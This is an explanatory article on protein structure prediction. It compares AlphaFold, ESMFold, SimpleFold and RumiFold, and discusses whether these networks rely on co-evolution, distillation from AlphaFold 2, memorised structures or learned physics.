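Yoo compares alignments to the hand-designed image features that computer vision used before deep learning. On this view, alignments are useful but limit a system to the cases its designers had in mind. Latent Space calls alignments an inductive bias that hurts generalisation. Some proteins have no known relatives, and newly designed proteins have no evolutionary history. The review *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* therefore recommends alignment-free predictors for these orphan and synthetic sequences.

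Antibodies are a commercially important example. Proteins that have worked together for millions of years may show correlated changes where they touch. An immune system can develop an antibody against a new target within weeks, so the pair has no such history. AlphaFold 3 succeeds on 73% of ordinary protein complexes but only 47% of those with antibodies, a gap of 26 points. The gap is 20 points for ESMFold2 when it uses its language model without an alignment, partly because it scores lower on ordinary complexes.

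Giving ESMFold2 an alignment raises its score on antibodies from 50% to 53%. That change is small enough to be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that alignments make antibody predictions worse. Training with alignments could still do so, since a network that always receives one may learn less about how to predict from a single sequence. ESMFold2 can run with or without an alignment, but comparing it with AlphaFold 3 can't isolate this effect because the two systems also differ in architecture and other aspects of training.

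### Evolutionary statistics in the weights

A language model might also depend on related sequences without receiving them as input. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) examined how ESM-2 predicts contacts. They note that, at every model size, its accuracy correlates strongly with the number of similar sequences in its training set. If ESM-2 had learned the physics of folding, we would not expect it to do better on proteins with many relatives.

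They then extracted the model's couplings with a method they call the categorical Jacobian, which works as follows.

1. Change residue i of a protein to amino acid a, leaving the rest of the sequence alone.
2. Record how the network's prediction for every amino acid b at every other position j changes.
3. Repeat this for all positions and all twenty amino acids.
4. Combine the 400 values for each pair of positions into one score, and treat the highest scores as contacts.

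In the K–E family, changing the K at position 1 to an E should raise the probability the network assigns to K at position 2. For a protein of 100 residues, there are 2,000 possible changes and the network produces 2,000 outputs for each, which gives a table of 4 million numbers. The table has the same form as the couplings that direct-coupling analysis fits to an alignment, so Zhang and colleagues could compare the two.

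On 1,431 proteins, 80% of the amino acid pairs that ESM-2 ranked highest were true contacts, compared with 67% for a standard coupling calculation on alignments. The test counted the L/2 highest-scoring pairs that were far apart along the chain, where L is the protein's length. ESM-2's couplings also agreed more closely with those from alignments as the model grew, up to about 150 million parameters. These results are good evidence that the network encodes co-evolution, because the method uses neither structures nor a trained contact predictor. The higher accuracy suggests that the network also combines information across families. For example, it gives a coupling for pairs of amino acids that never occur together in a particular alignment.

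Storing a separate table of couplings for each family would take too much space. A protein of 100 residues has 4,950 pairs of positions, each with 20 × 20 couplings, so its table needs about 2 million numbers. A network with 3 billion parameters could hold only about 1,500 such tables in full. Most couplings are close to zero and would compress well, but sharing patterns between families would save much more space.

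Zhang and colleagues found evidence of such sharing by hiding an entire protein except for two touching segments of 11 residues each. They then revealed more of the sequence and checked when the predicted contacts returned. For segments close together along the chain, about half the contacts returned once the network could use 16 residues on each side. Revealing neighbouring residues worked roughly three times as well as revealing the same number of random ones. If the network first had to identify the whole protein, scattered residues should have helped about as much. In SusD, a bacterial protein that binds starch, the contact between two helices nearly 200 positions apart was absent when 13 neighbouring residues were visible on each side and complete with 14. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 looks up pairs of sequence fragments that tend to occur together, and that different protein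 families can share these pairs.

The language models also make some of the same mistakes as AlphaFold 2. Zhang and colleagues tested shortened variants of 18 proteins, each missing part of a folded region. One variant of human myoglobin lacks two helices. This leaves a cleft lined with residues that normally avoid water, so the variant probably doesn't keep its usual shape. ESMFold nevertheless predicted a structure within 0.81 Å of the matching part of the full protein, and AlphaFold 2 came within 0.49 Å. The evolutionary information describes the full-length protein in both cases, whether it comes from an alignment, as in AlphaFold 2, or from the language model's weights, as in ESMFold.

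*Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling* (Batra and Keluskar, 2026) challenges the idea that language models infer contacts from co-evolution. Batra and Keluskar renamed the amino acids consistently, for example changing every K to L and every E to W. Direct-coupling analysis predicts the same contacts after this renaming because it uses only the pattern of matches and differences between columns. The table shows the share of each method's original predicted contacts that remained after the renaming. MSA Transformer is a language model that takes an alignment as input, and AMPLIFY is a single-sequence model from another group.

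| Method | Arbitrary renaming | Renaming among similar amino acids |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling calculation | 100% | 100% |
| ESM-2 (650 million parameters) | 1.5% | 66% |
| MSA Transformer | 15% | 54% |
| AMPLIFY | 6% | 41% |

The samples are small, with nine proteins for ESM-2 and three or four for the other language models. Renaming among similar amino acids also affects only 15 of the 20 amino acids, but a control on cytochrome c suggests that this is not why it does less damage than arbitrary renaming. It changed 76 of the protein's 104 residues and preserved 70% of the contacts, whereas random substitutions at the same positions preserved about 1%. Larger versions of ESM-2 did no better with arbitrary renaming.

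Batra and Keluskar conclude that the models match patterns of particular amino acids rather than calculating contacts from column statistics. For ESM-2, this is compatible with the account by Zhang and colleagues. ESM-2 receives a single sequence, which has no column statistics, and any couplings in its weights would apply to particular amino acids in particular fragments. Renaming the amino acids prevents the network from recognising those fragments, even if it learned the couplings from co-evolution. The result for MSA Transformer is more informative because the renamed alignment still contains all the evidence that the coupling calculation uses, yet the model loses 85% of its contacts. Even a network that receives an alignment can therefore depend heavily on what it learned about natural amino acids in training. AlphaFold 2 might fail the same test, but Batra and Keluskar did not include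 it.

If language models store evolutionary statistics, they still depend on a protein's relatives even without an alignment. A protein with few relatives in the databases also has few in the training set. Shared fragments may give a language model some advantage with such proteins, since it can use a pair of fragments from unrelated families when a search for whole related proteins would find nothing. But Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist at Seoul National University, told Scientific American that his team had found the original ESMFold not especially good at unusual structures, particularly in metagenomic data. He most wants to know how well ESMFold2 predicts proteins very different from those already known.

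## Folding proteins with ordinary transformer blocks

ESMFold2 can work without an alignment, but it still builds a table of residue pairs and processes it with triangle multiplication. In September 2025, researchers at Apple released SimpleFold, a structure predictor made of standard transformer blocks, with no alignment, pair representation, triangle updates or equivariant layers (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Wang also led the 2023 study that predicted the shapes of small molecules from raw atom positions.

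SimpleFold resembles a program that generates images from text. The amino acid sequence takes the place of the text prompt, and the output is a position for every atom except the hydrogens.

### From noise to coordinates

SimpleFold uses flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion method in AlphaFold 3. Each training example involves three steps:

1. The software takes the true atom positions x and draws a random starting position for each atom, the noise ε.
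2. It picks a time t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two: xₜ = t x + (1 − t) ε. At t = 0 this is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the protein.
3. The network receives xₜ, t and the sequence s, and predicts the velocity that would carry each atom from its noise position to its true one, which is x − ε.

Suppose an atom's true coordinate is 8 and its noise coordinate is −2. The correct velocity is 8 − (−2) = 10. At t = 0.25 the atom is at 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × (−2) = 0.5. Moving at a velocity of 10 for the remaining 0.75 takes it to 8.

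The main loss is the squared error of the predicted velocity v, averaged over the N atoms:

L_flow = (1/N) ‖v(xₜ, s, t) − (x − ε)‖²

A second term rewards correct distances. The software uses the predicted velocity to estimate the finished structure in one jump, xₜ + (1 − t) v, and takes every pair of atoms within 15 Å of each other in the true structure. If d is the error in a pair's distance, then

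L_lDDT = 1 − average of σ(d)

σ(d) = ¼ [ S(0.5 − d) + S(1 − d) + S(2 − d) + S(4 − d) ]

S is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The ordinary lDDT score counts a distance as right or wrong at each cut-off, so a slight improvement often leaves it unchanged and gives training nothing to follow. With the sigmoid, every improvement counts a little. A perfect distance contributes 0.80, and one that is 3 Å out contributes 0.30. (Wang and colleagues print the average without subtracting it from 1, but it rises as predictions improve, so training presumably minimises its complement.)

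The full objective is

L = L_flow + α(t) L_lDDT

The weight α is 1 during the main training. During fine-tuning it stays at 1 until t = 0.5 and then rises to 5 at t = 1, when the structure is nearly finished. A protein and its mirror image have the same internal distances, so the network has to learn handedness from the flow term, which compares positions.

SimpleFold predicts a structure by starting from noise, then repeatedly computing a velocity and moving the atoms a short way, normally for 500 steps. It cannot reach the structure in one step because many combinations of noise and structure are possible early on, and the best prediction is an average over them. The version with about 700 million parameters scores the same GDT on CAMEO proteins with 200 steps as with 500, but its score falls from 79 to 61 with 50 steps.

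### What the network still knows about proteins

The network has three parts, all built from the same kind of block. An atom encoder processes the noisy positions, and the network averages the encoder's outputs over the atoms in each residue. A much larger residue trunk, with 8 to 36 blocks, then processes the resulting vectors, one per residue. An atom decoder turns each residue's vector into velocities for its atoms.

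These blocks are general, but the system around them contains a good deal of knowledge about proteins.

| Place | What remains | Knowledge it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Embeddings from ESM-2, the 3-billion-parameter version | Evolutionary statistics |
| Inputs | A reference conformer for each amino acid, with elements and charges | Typical local geometry, from rule-based chemistry software |
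| Architecture | Averaging atoms into residues; atoms attend only to those of nearby residues | A protein is a chain of residues |
| Training procedure | The lDDT term | Accuracy depends on local distances |
| Training procedure | Random rotations; superimposing the structures before measuring error | Orientation is arbitrary |
| Training procedure | More practice at times close to t = 1 | Side chains need fine adjustment |
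| Training data | Structures predicted by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold | Whatever those networks learned |

The ESM-2 embeddings are probably the most important input, since they replace an alignment. SimpleFold's size labels exclude the frozen ESM-2 language model, so even the 100M version needs about 3.1 billion parameters to make a prediction.

Wang and colleagues tested the lDDT term by fine-tuning the 700M model with different weights. Without the term, lDDT over all atoms on CAMEO proteins was 71, compared with 77 at a constant weight of 1, while GDT was 78.5 in both cases. The term improves local detail but doesn't change the overall shape. They prefer the rising weight, though it scored slightly lower than the constant one on most measures. All three versions had used the term in earlier training, so the test doesn't measure its full value.

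### Accuracy by model size

Wang and colleagues tested six sizes of their model on 183 CAMEO proteins from 2022 and 70 targets from CASP14. The lDDT scores cover all atoms. RoseTTAFold2 is another specialised network that uses alignments, while OmegaFold uses a language model. Other researchers made AlphaFlow and ESMFlow by fine-tuning AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold with flow matching.

| System | CAMEO22 GDT | CASP14 GDT | CASP14 lDDT |
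|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 84.4 | 78.3 | 77.8 |
| RoseTTAFold2 | 84.5 | 74.0 | 63.8 |
| AlphaFlow | 80.8 | 66.1 | 63.2 |
| ESMFold | 82.6 | 62.2 | 63.7 |
| OmegaFold | 76.7 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| ESMFlow | 77.4 | 53.9 | 52.5 |
| SimpleFold 100M | 74.6 | 51.3 | 53.7 |
| SimpleFold 360M | 78.2 | 58.5 | 61.7 |
| SimpleFold 700M | 78.8 | 59.1 | 63.0 |
| SimpleFold 1.1B | 79.3 | 60.7 | 64.0 |
| SimpleFold 1.6B | 79.9 | 63.0 | 66.0 |
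| SimpleFold 3B | 80.2 | 63.9 | 66.6 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that the largest SimpleFold model reaches 95% of AlphaFold 2's GDT score on CAMEO. If error is measured as distance from a perfect score, SimpleFold's is 27% larger than AlphaFold 2's on CAMEO and 66% larger on CASP14. Wang and colleagues attribute AlphaFold 2's strength on CASP14 partly to templates, but they ran it without templates, so its use of multiple sequence alignments is a more likely reason.

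Results on proteins without relatives fit this explanation. An alignment adds no information for these proteins, and the large gap seen on CASP14 disappears. On 77 orphan proteins, SimpleFold 3B scores 73 GDT to AlphaFold 2's 75, and 65 to 62 on all-atom lDDT. On 62 artificially designed proteins, it scores 88 GDT to AlphaFold 2's 85.

ESMFold is a closer comparison because, like SimpleFold, it relies on ESM-2. SimpleFold 3B's mean GDT is 1.7 points higher than ESMFold's on CASP14 but 2.4 points lower on CAMEO. ESMFold has the higher median GDT on CASP14, 71.1 to 70.3.

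Accuracy rises with model size, and more steeply on the harder test. But the 3B model also trained on about four times as many structures as the others, and with batches six times as large as those for the four smallest models, so the trend isn't purely an effect of size.

SimpleFold also saves less computation than its architecture suggests. For a chain of 256 residues, one pass through SimpleFold 3B takes 1.4 trillion operations, against 31 trillion for AlphaFold 2, but SimpleFold makes hundreds of passes. On an H100 processor, it takes 37 seconds with 500 steps or 16 with 200, while AlphaFold 2 takes 8. At 1,024 residues, SimpleFold takes 111 seconds with 500 steps or 45 with 200, while AlphaFold 2 takes 112. SimpleFold compares better on long chains because it avoids triangle operations, which require much more computation as chains grow.

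### Tests by another group

In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) ran SimpleFold's released models on three newer test sets. The table below gives the GDT scores. AlphaFold 3 is the only system in the table that received alignments.

| System | FoldBench (334 chains) | CASP16 (155 domains) | CAMEO 2025 (200 chains) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 91.4 | 81.8 | 93.2 |
| ESMFold | 82.7 | 71.0 | 86.3 |
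| SimpleFold 3B | 78.0 | 64.7 | 90.2 |
| SimpleFold 700M | 76.5 | 64.1 | 88.9 |
| SimpleFold 100M | 71.1 | 58.9 | 83.5 |

SimpleFold beats ESMFold on CAMEO 2025 but loses by about five points on FoldBench and six on CASP16. Going from 700 million to 3 billion parameters adds between 0.6 and 1.5 points, even with the extra training data. The case for scaling looks weaker on these results than on the original CASP14 scores.

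One possible reason is overlap between the CASP14 proteins and the training data. SimpleFold was trained on PDB structures only up to May 2020, but it was also trained on AlphaFold 2's predictions, and the date limit does not exclude predictions for the CASP14 proteins or their relatives. Wang and colleagues describe filtering the predictions by confidence but not by similarity to the test proteins. Lu and colleagues removed predicted structures from their own model's training data if the sequences were at least 30% identical to a CASP14 or CAMEO22 target. No one has measured how much such overlap helps SimpleFold, and ESMFold was also trained on AlphaFold 2's predictions.

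### Distance without a table of pairs

A network without a pair representation has to compare residues through attention alone. Blopig's *Is attention all you need for protein folding?* calls this a big concession and notes that removing pair processing from ESMFold hurt it more than giving it a trivial structure module. The article also explains why ordinary attention has trouble with distance in three dimensions.

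Transformers commonly encode a position with sines and cosines. The match between two encoded positions p and q then behaves like cos(p − q), which is close to 1 − (p − q)²/2 when p and q are close. Attention weights are exponentials of such scores, so they fall off smoothly with distance. With three coordinates, the score is a sum of three cosines and depends on direction as well as distance. Two residues 3 units apart along one axis have a score of cos 3 + 1 + 1 = 1.01. If they are 3 units apart along the diagonal, the score is 3 cos(3/√3) = −0.48, and the attention weight is 4.4 times smaller. At a separation of 0.5 units, the two weights differ by only 0.2%. The network has to learn to combine encodings at different scales so that direction stops mattering.

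A writer on Blopig guesses that plain transformers can learn long-range contacts but that fine details will probably still need custom architectures. The poor SimpleFold predictions that Wang and colleagues show suggest the opposite, because the helices and sheets are mostly right but their relative positions are wrong. ESMFold, which has a pair representation, fails on some of the same proteins, so Wang and colleagues blame the ESM-2 embeddings that both systems use. If they are right, a larger trunk can't fully solve the problem.

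### Several shapes for one protein

SimpleFold can produce a different structure from each random start, and adding noise at each step makes the predictions more varied. Wang and colleagues tested this ability on ATLAS, a collection of physical simulations of proteins in motion. For each of 82 proteins, they generated 250 structures and compared them with the simulated ones. SimpleFold had not been trained on simulations, but its estimates of how much each protein moves had a correlation of 0.44 with the simulations. AlphaFold 2 reached 0.10, or 0.22 when it received random subsets of its alignment. However, by one measure, AlphaFold 2's predicted distribution of atom positions was closer to the simulated distribution.

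After training on simulations, SimpleFold beats AlphaFlow at predicting which buried residues become exposed, which can reveal places for drugs to bind. AlphaFlow is better on most other measures. Wang and colleagues describe SimpleFold as consistently better than ESMFlow, but in their table it does worse on four of 13 measures.

The SimpleFold paper also tests models on proteins with two experimentally known shapes, generating five structures for each protein and comparing them with both shapes. For proteins that change shape when they bind another molecule, SimpleFold 3B scores 0.89 out of 1 and AlphaFlow scores 0.86. For proteins that switch folds, both score about 0.73.

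*Polyformer* (2026) is more critical of SimpleFold. It reports that for each of two protein domains that simulations suggest are flexible, 298 of 300 SimpleFold samples had essentially the same shape. This result may depend on the noise setting, which Wang and colleagues raise from 0.01 for single predictions to 0.6 or 0.8 for ensembles. Still, SimpleFold's training data, which consist of PDB structures and AlphaFold 2's single best predictions, contain little information about how often a protein takes each shape.

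### Where the training structures came from

SimpleFold's training data raise a larger difficulty for anyone who wants to use it as evidence against specialised design.

| Source | Structures | Who or what produced them |
|---|---|---|
| PDB | About 160,000 | Experimenters |
| AlphaFold Database, SwissProt proteins | About 270,000 | AlphaFold 2 |
| AFESM, one per cluster | 1.9 million | AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold |
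| AFESM, up to ten per cluster (3B model only) | 8.6 million | AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold |

The AlphaFold Database is a public collection of AlphaFold 2's predictions, and AFESM groups the predictions of both networks by similarity. SwissProt is a hand-curated set of protein sequences. Fewer than 2% of the 3B model's roughly 9 million training structures come from experiments. Fine-tuning uses only the PDB and SwissProt sets, but predictions still make up more than 60% of those structures.

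SimpleFold has none of AlphaFold 2's specialised parts, but it was trained on millions of protein structures that AlphaFold 2 predicted. Training one model on another's predictions is called distillation. SimpleFold may therefore have acquired, through its training data, knowledge that DeepMind built into AlphaFold 2's network.

*SeedFold* presents large-scale distillation as a response to AlphaFold 3's more general structure module, which has less built-in knowledge. Its training set contained 26.5 million structures, 147 times as many as its experimental set. Most came from running AlphaFold 2's weights on metagenomic sequences.

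ESMFold2 has a similar problem. Biohub lists the PDB and the AlphaFold Database as its training data, and Latent Space describes the ESM system as a distillation of AlphaFold that depends indirectly on alignments. ESMFold2 kept its geometric layers, so the doubt concerns only its independence from alignments, whereas SimpleFold's independence from the geometric architecture is also in doubt.

### Representing a solution and discovering it

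Suppose a researcher has three measurements of a relationship she knows to be linear. She fits a straight line, which has two adjustable numbers. A curve with 50 adjustable numbers could also pass through the three points, but it could do almost anything between them. If she then fits this flexible curve to 1,000 points read off her line, it will follow the line closely. The flexible curve could always represent the line, but the three measurements were not enough to pick it out. Her knowledge that the relationship was linear supplied the missing information, which the 1,000 points then contained.

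Distillation gives the same kind of evidence about a plain network. SimpleFold's accuracy shows that ordinary transformer blocks, given ESM-2 embeddings, can represent a good approximation to the mapping from sequence to structure, and that standard training can find it with millions of labelled examples, which was not a given. It doesn't show that the same network would have found the solution from the PDB alone, which was the situation DeepMind faced in 2020.

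The teacher's predictions also go beyond its training data, covering millions of proteins without experimental structures. How AlphaFold 2 generalized to those proteins depended on its inductive bias, so the predictions reflect that bias.

### Training without AlphaFold 2's predictions

To address this objection, Wang and colleagues trained a 700M-parameter model on PDB structures alone, then ran two rounds of self-distillation on the sequences in their usual training set. DeepMind had used one round of self-distillation for AlphaFold 2.

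| Training structures for the 700M model | CAMEO22 GDT | CASP14 GDT |
|---|---|---|
| PDB only | 72.6 | 50.1 |
| One round of self-distillation | 74.1 | 55.6 |
| Two rounds | 74.9 | 56.5 |
| AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold predictions | 78.8 | 59.1 |

Two rounds of self-distillation give SimpleFold's plain network about 70% of the improvement on CASP14 that it gets from training on specialised teachers' predictions, and 37% on CAMEO. This is the best available evidence that much of SimpleFold's ability doesn't depend on AlphaFold 2.

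It has two limits. Wang and colleagues had already selected the sequences used for the self-distilled models by AlphaFold 2's and ESMFold's confidence, from clusters based partly on predicted structures, so those two models still influenced which proteins the new models learned from. All the new models also received ESM-2 embeddings, so "PDB only" describes the structures, not the evolutionary data.

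The remaining gap also does not show that the plain network lacked geometry in its architecture. Wang and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold 2's predictions are better because it used alignments. A plain network might learn just as much from a teacher that had alignments but no triangle operations. Separating the effect of geometry in the architecture from that of alignments would require training ESMFold's trunk and SimpleFold's on the same PDB structures, with the same embeddings and no predicted structures.

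A rough comparison with OpenFold favours the specialised design. OpenFold scored 81 lDDT on CAMEO proteins after training on 10,000 chains, while the PDB-only SimpleFold scored 80 on alpha carbons after training on about 160,000 structures. OpenFold also used alignments and the test proteins differ, so the sixteenfold difference in training data does not measure the architecture's benefit. The earlier *FoldToken2* (2024) trained a 12-layer transformer by flow matching on only about 16,000 structures, without alignments, and reported that it did not work as well as expected. The small dataset may explain this result, but so may limited computation, since the model was trained for one day on a single processor.

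### A language model for text that folds proteins

Lu and colleagues went further than SimpleFold with RumiFold, which uses Qwen3-8B, a general chat model, as its trunk. They froze Qwen's weights and trained about 700 million parameters in small added matrices. A frozen ESMC model supplies the embeddings, and a single linear layer maps the final vectors to a frame for each residue. RumiFold has no pair representation and scores 75.6 GDT on FoldBench, about one point below SimpleFold 700M.

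RumiFold is also a distilled model, trained on 1.6 million structures from the PDB and the AlphaFold Database. It borrows recycling and the frame-aligned point error from AlphaFold 2, which shows how much of that design can be kept when the network's layers are replaced. Pretraining on text gave it no lasting advantage in folding. In small trials where Lu and colleagues trained all the weights, the model pretrained on text led one started from random weights early on, but the lead was gone by 16,000 updates.

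RumiFold and ESMFold2 are useful to compare because both use a 6-billion-parameter ESMC model and were trained on the PDB and AlphaFold 2's predictions. ESMFold2 adds a pair representation, triangle multiplication and diffusion. On FoldBench's single chains, ESMFold2 without an alignment is 4 lDDT points behind AlphaFold 3, while the version of RumiFold trained only to fold is 13 behind. The difference is much larger for complexes. ESMFold2 predicts 70% of protein–protein interfaces acceptably, compared with 43% for RumiFold, and for antibodies it predicts 50%, compared with 1%. The two systems also differ in training computation, in their losses and in how much of the network was trained, so the pair representation may not explain the whole gap.

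## Whether the network learned physics, evolution or remembered structures

Built-in geometry may have helped AlphaFold 2 learn general principles of how protein chains pack together. If so, the network should also work on shapes unlike those in its training data. Or the geometry may mainly have helped it store and reuse known structures. Either would be useful to biologists, but general principles would apply to many more problems.

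Debates on this question often run three claims together:

- AlphaFold accurately predicts structures that resemble those in the PDB.
- AlphaFold has learned an energy function, a score for how well any given shape suits a sequence.
- AlphaFold simulates folding, passing through the same stages as a real chain.

A system could predict structures accurately by copying those of similar known proteins, without being able to score an unfamiliar shape. It could also score finished shapes perfectly without reproducing the steps, in order, by which a chain folds into them.

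### What accurate structures imply

AlphaFold 2's accuracy on proteins similar to known structures is well established. Jumper and colleagues report in their supplement that accuracy remains high on new folds, and OpenFold's experiments with held-out folds support this. The network therefore doesn't simply copy whole structures, though it did have sequence alignments for these proteins.

AlphaFold 2 also learned some regularities that its designers did not specify. Hydrogen bonds, weak attractions between a hydrogen atom and a nearby oxygen or nitrogen, help hold helices and sheets together. AlphaFold 2 forms them correctly even though its score has no term for them. This shows that it learned the geometry these bonds produce, but it could have done so from atom positions in the PDB without representing the force itself.

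Some of AlphaFold 2's successes would be hard to explain if it computed the physics of the chain it receives. Certain proteins fold only around a haem, an iron-containing group. AlphaFold 2 can predict their folded shape even though its input does not include the haem. An accurate simulation of the chain alone should leave it unfolded. Jumper and colleagues explain that training favours the structure most likely to appear in the PDB, and the PDB entries for these proteins include the haem.

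### The learned-energy hypothesis

A protein generally folds into the shape with the lowest free energy, roughly its most stable one. To predict that shape from the sequence alone, a program needs a way to score shapes and a way to search an astronomical number of them. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, propose that AlphaFold 2 has learned to score shapes but needs the alignment for the search. On this view, the network uses co-evolution to find roughly the right shape, and its later layers then improve it step by step.

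They use "energy" loosely, to mean a function that has its best value near the true structure and generally tracks how likely the sequence is to adopt a given shape. To test whether AlphaFold 2 had learned such a function, they gave it a protein's sequence without an alignment and measured how well it ranked decoys, which are candidate structures of varying quality.

1. Supply the decoy through the template input.
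2. Replace the decoy's amino acids with gaps and remove most of its side-chain atoms, so that the template contains a shape but no sequence.
3. Run the network and multiply three numbers: its predicted lDDT, its predicted TM-score, and the TM-score between the decoy and the output.

The TM-score measures how similar two structures are overall, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 usually means that they have the same fold. A decoy's score is the product of the network's two confidence scores and the TM-score between the decoy and the output. The TM-score is necessary because the network can confidently predict a structure unlike the decoy. If both confidence scores are 0.9, a decoy with a TM-score of 0.95 to the output scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.77, while one with a TM-score of 0.4 scores only 0.32.

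Roney and Ovchinnikov ran this test on 133 proteins, each with thousands of decoys. They compared AlphaFold 2 with DeepAccNet, a neural network built to estimate the accuracy of protein structures, and with the hand-designed energy function of Rosetta, a long-established modelling program.

| Method | Rank correlation with true quality | TM-score of the top-ranked decoy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, no alignment | 0.925 | 0.933 |
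| DeepAccNet | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta | 0.760 | 0.901 |

The network's own predictions for these proteins averaged only 0.408 when it had neither an alignment nor a decoy, so it could recognise good structures that it could not find. It also outperformed every method entered in CASP14's contest for judging predictions, which is stronger evidence because the CASP14 structures were newer than its training data.

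Roney and Ovchinnikov then used the score to guide a search. They linked two copies of AlphaFold 2, one to generate candidate structures and one to score them, and adjusted the first copy's input to raise the score. This improved the TM-score by more than 0.1 on 50 of 123 proteins, compared with running AlphaFold 2 on the sequence alone. Some searches got stuck on wrong structures, but those structures scored low, which means the search failed rather than the scoring.

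The experiments are good evidence that, even without an alignment, AlphaFold 2 can score how well a structure fits a sequence, but they don't show that the score follows physical energy. The weights may contain evolutionary statistics, as those of protein language models do, and the network could give poor decoys low scores because they look unlike real proteins. In a stricter test, the network would have to choose between two real structures of the same protein.

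### Proteins with two folds

Fold-switching proteins make such a test possible. In RfaH, for example, a bacterial protein that helps control which genes the cell reads, one end forms helices when the protein is inactive and a sheet when it is active. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) studied 92 fold switchers in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*. They applied Roney and Ovchinnikov's ranking method to each protein's two known structures, and it picked the more stable one 50% of the time, no better than chance.

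Comparing two observed folds is harder than ranking decoys. Experimenters have seen both folds, so their energies probably differ much less than those of a true structure and a poor decoy. AlphaFold 2's score seems to distinguish plausible folds from implausible ones, but not to indicate which of two plausible folds has the lower energy.

Chakravarty and colleagues also counted how often AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 could produce both folds. Two of the methods they tried alter the alignment to encourage more varied predictions. SPEACH_AF masks some of the alignment's columns, and AF-Cluster divides it into small groups of similar sequences.

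| Method | Proteins with both folds predicted (of 92) |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, standard | 11 |
| AlphaFold 2, version for complexes | 12 |
| AlphaFold 2 with SPEACH_AF | 7 |
| AlphaFold 2 with AF-Cluster | 18 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 7 |
| All methods together | 32 |

Both folds of all 92 proteins were probably in AlphaFold 2's training data. Seven further proteins had a fold that neither system had trained on, and about 280,000 more predictions for them produced one success. Five of the seven are distant relatives of RfaH, and the success was the one whose switching end is closest in sequence to RfaH's. The sample is small and not very varied, and one of the other two proteins may not switch folds at all.

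The strongest evidence for memorisation comes from RfaH. On its first pass, AlphaFold 2 used the alignment and predicted the active form, in which the switching end is a sheet. Recycling then turned the sheet into helices, although the alignments used at each pass still led to a sheet when run separately. When given only the sequence of the switching end, with no alignment or recycling, the network predicted helices all 25 times, but in experiments this piece forms a sheet on its own. The simplest explanation is that the network associates the sequence with the helical structure in the PDB.

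A direct test of memorisation requires a network that has never trained on a protein's second fold. Bryant and Noé (2024), in *Structure prediction of alternative protein conformations*, built such a network, CFold, which succeeded on many smaller changes of shape. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, ran CFold on eight fold switchers, generating between 1,300 and 4,300 structures for each. AlphaFold 2 can predict both folds of seven of them. CFold predicted both folds of the only protein for which it had trained on both. Of the seven unseen folds, it predicted one with high confidence and a TM-score of at least 0.6, but none reached the threshold of 0.8 that Bryant and Noé had used.

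CFold may also have failed because it was trained on fewer structures, a little over 50,000. Schafer and Porter answer that OpenFold was nearly as accurate with 10,000 chains as with the full set. But that finding concerns average accuracy on ordinary proteins, and a network may need more varied data to learn unusual folds. Schafer and Porter acknowledge that the strongest test would be to retrain AlphaFold 2 on everything except these second folds, which would take a lot of computation.

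Wayment-Steele and colleagues, who developed AF-Cluster, interpret their results differently. In *Predicting multiple conformations via sequence clustering and AlphaFold2* (2023), they applied it to KaiB, a protein in the daily clock of some bacteria. AF-Cluster predicted that one KaiB variant would prefer the opposite fold to its better-known relative, and laboratory tests confirmed this. They also designed three mutations that successfully switched another variant to its second fold.

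Porter's group has disputed how AF-Cluster works. Schafer, Chakravarty and colleagues (2024), in *Sequence clustering confounds AlphaFold2*, found that random samples of the alignment outperformed the clusters, and that AF-Cluster wrongly predicted that some single-fold KaiB proteins switch folds. *ColabFold predicts alternative protein structures from single sequences, coevolution unnecessary for AF-cluster* (2023) reproduced AF-Cluster's KaiB predictions to within 2 Å on average without any alignment. The laboratory results still show that AlphaFold 2 can sometimes predict which of two folds a variant prefers. Since both KaiB folds were probably in its training data, these results don't show that it can predict a fold absent from that data.

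### Intermediate structures and folding pathways

AlphaFold 2 builds up its prediction gradually. Jumper and colleagues describe each intermediate structure as the network's best estimate at that stage and do not present the sequence as a folding pathway. To obtain these structures, DeepMind froze the trained network and trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 Evoformer blocks. Four passes through the network give 192 structures for every protein, and these improve smoothly after the first few blocks. In LmrP, the two domains form early, but their relative position keeps changing for longer. In a protein of 863 residues, the network moves the domains through physically impossible arrangements, which appear as long strings in DeepMind's video.

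Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, tested whether the intermediate structures that prediction programs produce resemble those in real folding. They studied eight programs and 170 proteins with experimental data on how they fold. DeepMind supplied the AlphaFold 2 structures, generated without templates.

Outeiral and colleagues first looked at the number of stages in which a protein folds. Of the 170 proteins, 90 fold in a single step and 80 pass through an intermediate. The researchers tracked when contacts formed between a protein's helices and sheets, and counted a single burst of contacts as one step. AlphaFold 2's structures gave the right answer 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 66% for a simple formula that used only the length of the chain.

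For 79 of the single-step proteins, the researchers also compared when the structure formed in the network with the protein's measured folding rate. Proteins that formed later in AlphaFold 2 tended to fold more slowly, but the correlation was only −0.23. With one set of structures per protein, they could not claim it was significant.

AlphaFold 2 did worst on the intermediates. Experiments can show which parts of a partly folded protein have taken shape. Outeiral and colleagues compared these with the predictions by dividing the number of contacts found in both by the number found in either. If the experiment and the prediction each have 11 contacts and share two, the score is 2/20, or 0.1. AlphaFold 2 scored about 0.1 on seven of the nine proteins and higher on the two smallest. Between 30% and 40% of its intermediate structures also had colliding atoms.

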